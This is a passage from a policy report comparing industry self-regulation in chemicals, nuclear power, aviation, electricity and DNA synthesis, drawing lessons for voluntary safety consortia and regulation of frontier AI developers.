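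In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar non-members' plants. In the instrumental-variable estimates, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was not statistically significant. Most of the original difference therefore reflected which firms had joined. The instrumental-variable estimates were compatible with effects ranging from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase.

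The final version, published in 2013, was less favourable to the programme. It covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The size of the harm evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the method, but neither version found a benefit on average. Both versions assume that a firm that learns to cut pollution at one plant does not use the technique at its others. If it does, the New Jersey clean-up also directly affects pollution in Louisiana, and the instrument is invalid.

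Responsible Care may have done more to improve the chemical industry's reputation than to make its plants cleaner. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. Firms could get this benefit whether or not their plants became cleaner.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

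Responsible Care has a better record on accidents than on routine emissions, and accidents are closer to what people fear from frontier AI. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counts 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with. To account for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a rule on hazardous air pollutants as an instrument for membership. A firm that already had to cut those pollutants by law could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, while the rule itself, they argue, had nothing to do with explosions or falls. They estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 members'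 plants, a 69 percent reduction.

That figure is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. The instrument may also be flawed, because a firm that rebuilt part of a plant to meet the pollution rule might have made the plant safer at the same time.

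Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the same programme, if it did reduce accidents, did not also reduce pollution. An accident costs the firm money in damage, liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Chief executives had to sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, which may have been enough to get that attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm.

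AI developers may respond in the same way. A consortium might get them to correct oversights that are easy to fix and could embarrass them, such as a forgotten test, but not to delay a profitable model to protect people outside the company.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms had caught up.

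### When outside certification became compulsory

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that government rules covered 13 percent of what Responsible Care had originally asked of firms in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Support for the programme was fading, and critics had little faith in self-assessment. The association decided to make every member hire an independent, accredited auditor. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007.

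The change allowed researchers to study what outside checks add to an existing programme. They used difference-in-differences because emissions were falling throughout the industry, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the auditors' effect. Researchers had already argued over this problem in studies of 33/50, a voluntary programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran in the early 1990s. Innes and Sam (2008) recount that an early study attributed significant cuts in pollution to 33/50, but that Vidovic and Khanna argued the effect vanished once they accounted for changes over time.

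Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both findings held when the researchers allowed for self-selection.

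These studies have two main weaknesses. The requirement took effect for all members at about the same time, so anything else that affected only members in those years would distort the estimates. Serious accidents are also so rare that a real but moderate reduction might not show up.

Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that auditors would fix the programme. The most likely reason is that the auditors only certified that a firm had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress. Certification did not require any particular level of emissions. An AI developer could pass the same kind of audit by showing that it had a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities, even if it set the danger threshold so high that no model ever reached it.

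### Voluntary certification under ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the environmental standard that Prakash and Potoski used to illustrate their theory of clubs, has a better record, although its auditors also examine management systems. Potoski and Prakash found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In related work, they found that certified facilities also complied better with the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law. To deal with self-selection, they modelled a facility's decision to seek certification together with its later performance.

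Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash's emissions study one of the two most systematic on the subject. The other, by Michael Toffel, used a different method and also found larger reductions at certified facilities. Several earlier studies reported benefits too, but they relied on questionnaires, and in some the respondents were probably the managers who had chosen to adopt the standard.

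Studies disagree about whether certification reduces emissions. Andrew King and colleagues found in 2005 that certification showed that a facility was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Michael Russo found that early adopters had lower emissions than later ones, which could mean either that the standard takes years to work or that the most committed facilities adopted it first.

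The chemical association modelled its compulsory certification on ISO 14001, so the difference in results is puzzling. The difference may arise partly because facilities that volunteer for an ISO 14001 audit have often already decided to improve, an advantage that the statistical corrections may not fully remove. Responsible Care's audits covered all members, including unwilling ones. If this explanation is right, a voluntary certificate for AI developers could help customers and regulators identify the more careful firms without making the others more careful.

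### What an active regulator adds

US regulators have often given firms benefits in return for a promise to police themselves, though the value of that promise depends on what the firms do afterwards. Toffel and Short mention an EPA agreement that shielded livestock feedlots from enforcement while the industry took part in a study of its air emissions.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003. Some had told the EPA that they would look for their own violations and report them. These facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

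The finding about threats complicates the theory that firms restrain themselves because they fear a law. A threatened firm may promise restraint only to make the threat go away, so regulators still have to inspect it to find out whether it is keeping the promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their evidence also has a selection problem, because regulators tend to inspect the facilities they already worry about and to threaten the ones with something to hide. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the kind of firm involved.

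Regulators may also relax too soon. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so members were getting a form of official recognition for belonging to a programme that, on the best available evidence, had not reduced their pollution. If inspections make firms keep their promises, inspecting members less also weakened their incentive to do so.

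In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King looks back on this research and says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. The later studies of certification suggest that third-party evaluation does little good without that discipline. For an AI consortium, a regulator that can inspect firms and penalize them would probably add more than an auditor who reports only that the right procedures exist.

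### How commercial interests slow a committee

All of these studies begin with a finished code, but Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examines how long a committee takes to finish one. Simcoe's data came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. The task force's output slowed markedly between 1993 and 2003, as the internet turned from a largely academic network into a business.

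Commercial participation could coincide with delay for reasons other than conflict between companies, such as harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore compared documents on their way to becoming standards with informational documents from the same organization. Companies have less reason to fight over the informational documents because these do not have the status of a standard. Delay rose with commercial participation for the documents on their way to becoming standards, but not in the same way for the informational ones. Simcoe attributed the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard, as the theory of waiting contests predicts.

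The comparison is imperfect because companies may choose to join the committees with the most contentious subjects. Simcoe also measured the time taken to reach a standard, and a slower standard may be a better one. Delays could well be longer in AI safety, where some developers may prefer no rule.

### Why emissions are a poor guide to AI disasters

Chemical plants release pollution every day, and researchers can compare thousands of them each year, but the disasters that a frontier AI standard should prevent may never have happened before. Suppose ten developers each had the same chance of a serious accident as a plant in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, about 1.3 percent a year. The chance that none of them had an accident in five years would be about 53 percent. If a new standard halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 73 percent. Five years without an accident would be the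 most likely outcome either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the standard worked.

Researchers could instead measure something more frequent, such as how many safety tests a developer runs or how often its models refuse dangerous requests. But Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents, at least for a while, without reducing emissions, so a study of emissions alone would have missed its main benefit. The reverse could happen in AI, with every routine measure improving while the risk of a catastrophe stayed the same.

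A comparison group would also be hard to find. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to isolate. They could study Responsible Care because most chemical firms did not join. If an AI consortium recruited every frontier developer, there would be no non-members to compare them with.

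The chemical studies also depended on a law that required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same way. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because such data were lacking. To learn whether a voluntary AI standard works, legislators may first have to require all developers, whether or not they adopt the standard, to report the same information.

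## Case histories from nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear plants and airlines report shutdowns and accidents to their regulators in a common form, so both industries have the shared records that AI developers lack. Firms in both have also run joint safety bodies for decades. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers often study the two industries' regulators as possible blueprints for AI oversight. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, look instead at what the firms did voluntarily. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make two recommendations to national regulators and five to consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum and the one that NIST created.

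The paper's main claim is that voluntary initiatives can use the expertise and resources of frontier AI firms to reduce risk without burdening those firms excessively. The histories of nuclear power and aviation support that claim, but in both industries a regulator with legal power was responsible for much of the reduction in risk.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission's investigation helped persuade utilities to police themselves. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* recounts. They acted largely out of self-interest, since a utility that ran its reactors well could still lose them if an accident at another utility turned the public against nuclear power. The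 national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill gave the same explanation of INPO's origins. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the system from the organisation's own point of view. Every company with legal authority to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since INPO began. In 2007 it had 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, or roughly $3 million per member. The total budget was about eight times what the US government's AI testing centre now receives. INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. A council of mostly outsiders advises the board but cannot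 overrule it.

A team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work, test the operators in a simulator and compare what they see with "performance objectives" that INPO and the industry have written together. Some team members do the same jobs at other utilities, so the plant's staff have to explain their faults to people who are hard to mislead. These members also take good ideas back to their own utilities. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on these teams.

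In 1983 INPO began giving each chief executive an overall assessment of the company's plants. This became a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of nuclear safety substantially reduced). INPO gives the rating privately at the end of a visit, and members must keep the evaluation reports confidential.

If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. INPO can also suspend the utility's membership. It had never done so by 2007, just as the chemical association had never expelled anyone from Responsible Care. But a suspended utility would have had trouble getting insurance. INPO shares its evaluation reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, which checks them for anything that might make a member uninsurable. Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO in 2010, listed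 industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways INPO holds members to account.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sets the legal minimum, not INPO, and it can shut down a plant that falls below it. INPO's objectives often go beyond the law, and INPO says plants find them difficult to meet consistently. An AI consortium that wrote a minimum standard where no law set one would be attempting something different from INPO, and probably harder, because nobody could shut down a developer that ignored the standard.

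INPO and the NRC cooperate but keep their inspections separate. INPO encourages plants to show their results to the NRC, and it must make sure that somebody reports any defect that federal rules require a utility to disclose. The leaders of the two bodies also deal with each other directly. In June 1994, a week after INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote about specific concerns, the NRC's chairman replied that senior officials had discussed them with regional managers (NRC, 1994).

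The NRC has no seat on INPO's board, but it has a small role in judging how well utilities train their staff. A separate accrediting board makes those decisions. Utilities can hold no more than two of its five seats, and INPO chooses the members from a pool that includes people nominated by the NRC. NRC employees can also observe the board's sessions. A regulator that wanted some influence over an AI consortium without co-writing its standards could ask for a similar arrangement.

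### What the ratings achieved at Peach Bottom

INPO's ratings are normally secret, but the history of one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, is public. Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors there. In January 1988 Pate described the plant's decline in a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board, and Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988). Most of the account below comes from that letter.

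| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive that it is worried about supervision, accountability and "culture" |
| January 1986 | INPO gives the plant a 5, and Pate tells the chief executive that its standards are "unacceptably low" |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the two top executives privately after operators mishandle the control rods |
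| June 1986 | The NRC criticizes management's "defensive attitude", and its senior staff official asks to meet the chief executive |
| November 1986 | The NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately; INPO raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | The NRC rejects the company's explanation; INPO inspects the plant again and lowers its rating to 5 |
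| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board committee and asks the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

INPO recognized the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix it. Pate found the executives who received the warnings defensive and unwilling to accept that headquarters was at fault. INPO's link to the insurer, NEIL, did not help much either. NEIL had required the company to let it see INPO's evaluation reports from November 1984, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

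INPO's inspectors also missed the worst behaviour, and raised the plant's rating less than five months before the NRC closed it. Six engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional, exposed the operators. They told the company's managers what they had seen, without result, and then went to the NRC. In the company's internal investigation, interviewees alleged that operators had played video games and held rubber band fights, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

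The NRC's private complaints had been no more successful than INPO's. But once it had the engineers' evidence, it could order the reactors shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that it did so because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company's first recovery plan focused on the plant and its operators. INPO told the board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but any improvement was unlikely to last without changes at headquarters. At the chief executive's request, INPO had formed a panel of industry advisers, which agreed. The NRC did not accept the company's account either. Its chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard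 from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

INPO still had no legal right to evidence. When it asked for the files of the internal investigation in December 1987, the company refused. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and after a long telephone call the company let one INPO manager read the files at its headquarters. An AI safety institute that relies on voluntary access could face the same refusal, probably when it most needs the information.

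Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's report became public, according to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group. TMIA (2019) also quotes Pate's description of the plant as an embarrassment to the nation. In the second part of the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, the chief executive, J. Lee Everett, told employees that cultural change "must start at the very top". INPO had been making much the same criticism since 1984 without success, so the shutdown and INPO's criticism probably both contributed to this change in attitude.

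Because the NRC trusted INPO, it also used a report by the industry body as part of its case against a public inquiry. When petitioners asked for formal hearings into the causes of the trouble at Peach Bottom, the NRC replied that hearings were unnecessary because its own inspections and INPO's recent report already covered the subject, and the company's restart plan addressed their findings. In the experiments described earlier, voluntary programmes similarly reduced support for stricter government rules.

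Peach Bottom is only one plant, and its records are public because things went so badly. If a private rating of 4 persuaded another chief executive to replace a weak manager, outsiders would probably never hear about it. Confidentiality may make plant staff more candid, but it also makes INPO's successes very hard to verify.

### Has INPO made nuclear power safer?

The industry's record improved greatly in INPO's first 28 years. INPO's report compares the early 1980s with 2007:

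| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63 percent at a typical plant | Median above 91 percent |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | Six at a typical plant | None at most plants |
| Collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
| Industrial accident rate | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

These figures do not isolate INPO's effect. Every operator joined, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and later focused more on the equipment and events that mattered most for safety. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report by the industry's trade association, credits the NRC, INPO and this focus on risk together. Plants also acquired better equipment, and their staff gained decades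 of experience.

Most of the measures in the table also serve the utilities' commercial interests. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so managers had a good reason to prevent shutdowns even if they cared little about the public. Responsible Care showed a similar pattern. There is some evidence that it reduced accidents, which cost firms money, but no evidence that it reduced emissions. INPO may therefore have been most effective where improving safety also raised profits. AI developers should likewise find it easiest to cooperate on safety problems that also threaten their profits, such as the theft of their models.

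INPO's ratings are even less useful for measuring progress. The number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed fairly constant while INPO raised its standards, so a plant could improve considerably and keep the same rating.

A consortium that fails to prevent an accident may still stop other firms from repeating it. In 2002, after more than two decades of peer inspection, workers discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry and blames a weak safety culture, meaning managers and staff had not put safety first. It wrote up the case for the whole industry, recommended changes, and checked that every US plant had acted on them. The following year it also began special inspections for this kind of leak and corrosion.

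### Airlines, unions and government choose safety measures together

Airlines adopted a different arrangement, in which the regulator sits on the committee. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together airlines, aircraft and engine makers, pilots' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Industry, labour and government set it up in 1997, after several disasters had alarmed the public, and it adopted a target that a White House commission had already called for, an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The FAA and industry each provide one of the team's two chairs.

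The team's analysts started from accident reports and traced the events that led to each crash. They listed measures that could have interrupted that sequence and scored them for effectiveness and feasibility. The members then agreed on a package of measures, and each organisation committed to carrying out its part.

Suppose that flying an intact aircraft into the ground by mistake accounts for 30 percent of the risk of death, and that a new warning device would prevent 60 percent of those crashes. The device would cut the total risk by 18 percent, or by 9 percent if only half of flights had it. A training course that prevented 20 percent of another type of crash, responsible for 40 percent of the risk, would cut the total by 8 percent, but it might still be the better choice if it cost much less. With this method, unions, manufacturers and officials can argue about estimates rather than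 principles, but they need enough crashes to study.

The team reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than its target. It credited new aircraft and regulations as well as its own measures. It then set out to halve the remaining risk by 2025.

How much of the 83 percent drop in risk is due to the team depends on how far risk would have fallen without it. Flying had been getting safer for decades. If risk would have fallen by 5 percent a year anyway, it would have dropped by about 40 percent over the ten years, and the observed risk was about 72 percent below that level. If it would have fallen by 10 percent a year, the observed risk was about half the expected level. Even that would be a large effect, but the team would still share the credit with the FAA's rules and with manufacturers who would have improved their aircraft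 anyway.

Sometimes nobody can separate these influences even in principle. One of the team's earliest measures was a device like the one in the example, which compares an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew of an impending collision. A manufacturer had already developed it and some airlines had begun installing it before the FAA made it compulsory, in a rule that took full effect in 2005. The technology made the improvement possible, cooperation probably helped it spread, and the rule made airlines install it that would otherwise have waited.

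NASA may be the team member most relevant to AI safety institutes. It researches flight safety but cannot regulate airlines, so its position resembles that of an institute with a seat in a consortium. However, the team's published results do not isolate NASA's contribution, and NASA works beside a regulator that can turn a good idea into a rule. Aviation is therefore better evidence for including a regulator and technical experts together than for including a safety institute alone.

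The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025, reprinted by Vivaero) recommends that AI developers adopt aviation's approach to safety, especially its practice of keeping safety out of commercial competition. The article estimates that civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people, but that the risk on US airlines has recently been almost zero.

Sharing data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when planes and helicopters had come close to each other there. The risk per flight was tiny, but the pattern was visible in the data before the collision. An AI consortium that collected near-miss reports would need someone with the job of looking for such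 patterns and the authority to respond.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Simpson and colleagues chose industries in which consortia "have been key to improving safety outcomes". Their claim requires only that voluntary initiatives sometimes work, which successful cases can show, but such cases cannot show how often these initiatives fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked more widely and found that these efforts are rare. It judged only seven cases to be somewhat similar to AI development and had enough information to analyse six, too few to calculate a reliable success rate.

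Japan's nuclear operators belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which, like INPO, sends teams of peers to inspect plants. These inspections were evidently not enough to create a strong safety culture. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) concluded that the lack of such a culture in Japan was an important cause of the 2011 disaster.

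The oil industry tried to learn from INPO. Ellis and Pate told the Deepwater Horizon commission how self-regulation had changed nuclear power, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, liked the idea of a similar body for oil drilling but wanted it to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission recommended that the industry create one. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, founded the Center for Offshore Safety. INPO, by contrast, stays out of political campaigns for nuclear power because it believes that joining them would damage its credibility. An AI consortium that writes safety standards and lobbies on legislation would be more like the oil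 industry's arrangement than like INPO.

Reilly's condition points to the most serious difference between AI and the two model industries. Nuclear plants and airlines need the government's permission to operate, while in most places a developer needs no licence to train or release a frontier model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls commercial nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation", but also describes federal regulators as an important check on it. Peach Bottom suggests that this check was essential, at least for the worst operator. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, but those regulators would need real powers over AI developers before they could act as a check like the NRC.

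Firms may ask for those powers themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. But AI firms have less commercial reason to ask for regulation. Crashes kill an airline's own passengers and frighten others out of buying tickets, whereas the victims of an attack planned with an AI model may never have been the developer's customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, and that a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to much tougher aviation standards. It expresses the hope that AI can make similar progress without a catastrophe first.

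Measurement is another difficulty. Plane crashes and emergency reactor shutdowns are easy to count, and everyone agrees that they are failures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and that rapid changes in capability make any audit before release "a moving target". This is a stronger objection to copying the airlines' method than to copying INPO's, because INPO relied from the start on experienced people's judgement of how a company was run. Engineers from rival AI developers could probably judge whether test results reach the executives who approve a release, even if they disagreed about which test was best.

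INPO's two-year inspection schedule would be far too slow, though, because a frontier model can be superseded between inspections. Inspectors would do better to examine how a company makes decisions, which changes more slowly than its models, and to return whenever it plans an important release.

Competition may be the hardest obstacle. When INPO began, most American utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another. They continued to share safety information after some of their markets opened to competition, which suggests that cooperation can survive rivalry. But they kept data on costs and power sales private, which hid little about reactor safety. AI developers can't separate safety information from commercial information so easily. If a developer publishes a detailed report on whether its model can break into computer networks, the public learns about a danger,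 but rivals also learn how capable the model is. A developer that delays a release to finish its tests may also lose customers to a faster competitor, while a utility that pauses a reactor does not usually give its rivals a technical advantage.

Nuclear power is under more commercial pressure now than when INPO built its reputation. In a recent national report on nuclear safety, to which INPO contributed, the NRC says a surge in demand for clean energy, with plans to restart closed reactors and build new ones, is "testing industry leadership and INPO like never before". If INPO keeps its standards while utilities hurry to expand, that will be more encouraging for AI developers than its record from the years when the industry was building very little.

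## Case histories from electricity and DNA synthesis

For years, North American power companies and makers of synthetic DNA relied on standards that hardly any law required them to follow. Their histories are therefore a better test of how far companies will comply voluntarily than those of nuclear operators and airlines, which policed themselves under regulators that could already stop them from operating.

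### Forty years of voluntary rules for the power grid

Power companies share one transmission network, so a fault at one company can black out its neighbours. After a large blackout in 1965, the industry set up a reliability council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), on the advice of the federal energy regulator of the day. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) recounts that the council turned its members' criteria into voluntary standards and relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get companies to follow them. First and Faugust are lawyers at the present regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

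The industry lost faith in this arrangement before the public did. Power companies began to compete in the 1990s, and in 1997 a panel appointed by the council recommended that the council gain the authority to enforce its standards under federal oversight. Trade associations for utilities, independent generators and large customers supported a draft law, which the council's board approved in February 1999. Several members of Congress put the text into bills, but none passed. The firms asked for a law, unlike those in the models of self-restraint under threat, which behave well to avoid one. They probably did so because each company's supply depended on neighbours it could not discipline.

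On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost roughly $10 billion. The two governments' joint investigation found that several companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched power lines, and operators had lacked adequate training and the tools to see what was happening. NERC reported that studies of earlier large blackouts had identified the same problems. The industry therefore already knew what to do and had written much of it down, but some companies had not done it.

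Official pressure then increased in stages. By NERC's own timeline, it had rewritten its policies as 90 measurable standards by November 2004, and its board adopted them in February 2005. The next day FERC announced that the "good utility practice" it already required of transmission companies included following them, according to FMLink's *FERC requires compliance with new reliability standards* (2005). FERC thus officially recognized an industry text before any statute made it compulsory. In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which contained the industry's draft almost word for word. FERC chose NERC as the national standard-setter in 2006, and the first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007. Fines could range from $1,000 to $1 million a day, according to *Mandatory Electricity Reliability Standards* (2007), a blog's summary.

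### The industry drafts and the regulator sends back

NERC still writes the standards, through a process that must be open to public comment and balance the interests of those taking part. FERC approves a standard if it finds it reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. Otherwise FERC must send the standard back to NERC, because it cannot rewrite the text itself. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, and set a deadline. Under the statute, FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. FERC has refused to presume that a standard is acceptable merely because an accredited consensus process produced it.

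An industry committee can therefore delay a rule but cannot easily keep its subject from being addressed. The evidence on how strict the industry's drafts were suggests that FERC has needed its power to order new or revised standards. In 2006 it warned NERC not to submit compromises based on the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice if they did not protect the grid. FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007) reported that FERC approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposed standards the following March. First and Faugust say that FERC has since used its power to order standards frequently, and that this power has played an "out-sized" role. FERC would have had little reason to use it so often if the industry's drafts had regularly been satisfactory. But First and Faugust are FERC lawyers, so they may be inclined to see its interventions as necessary.

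The record on speed is mixed. FERC approved the first 83 standards within 20 months of the new law, but NERC had been working on many of those subjects for decades. New problems have taken longer. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic inverters, and groups of them sometimes shut off together after a minor fault. By the time FERC pressed NERC to bring more of these plants under its rules, NERC had produced at least a dozen reports on such incidents. FERC accepted NERC's proposal for which plants to include, despite an objection that it might cover some local facilities. In 2006, FERC doubted that an accredited consensus process could produce standards quickly enough. Almost two decades later, First and Faugust describe "a sense of urgency" at NERC about improving how it drafts them.

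The grid has had fewer failures of the kind seen in 2003. Trees have still caused outages, but none of these outages has cascaded across the network, and the worst cut power to about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust do not claim to know whether the standards or "sheer luck" explains the rarity of such failures. However, large blackouts in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011 occurred partly because operators could not see what was happening, which was also a problem in 2003. The Florida utility agreed to pay $25 million to settle possible violations.

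### How DNA suppliers agreed on a protocol

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence. Nearly all of these orders are legitimate, but a few sequences could help somebody make a dangerous virus or toxin. Screening means checking both the order and the customer before shipping. Concern grew in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was chosen to pose as little hazard as possible.

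*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes several attempts at a common standard. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to reduce misuse and partly to lobby for sensible regulation, but it depended on volunteers and became inactive. Five German firms formed another and drafted a code under which a human expert would examine worrying orders. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check. *Nature* called this a "standards war". Critics said the automated check would be less effective than the screening many firms already did, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it.

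Two months later GeneArt and DNA2.0 founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with three other companies, and its protocol closely resembled the German code. Although the firms could choose between forums, they did not settle on the laxest text. The criticism evidently influenced them, and so perhaps did the US government, which published its own draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch.

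Under the protocol, a member compares every order with databases of known sequences, including those of regulated pathogens. If the software finds a match, an expert accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for more information about the customer. The member also checks customers' names against official lists, independently verifies buyers of controlled sequences, and keeps its records for eight years.

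### What 80 percent of the market means

The five founders claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity in their launch announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, yet IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still puts its share at roughly 80 percent of the industry. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that it has "the majority" of world capacity. The original figure was self-reported, and capacity is an awkward measure of safety. A few big firms can account for most of the capacity while dozens of small ones sell without checks, and a customer whom every member turns away needs only one willing supplier. Eighty percent coverage could therefore reduce the risk by much less than 80 percent.

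Biosecurity funders have begun to count firms instead. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, add that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

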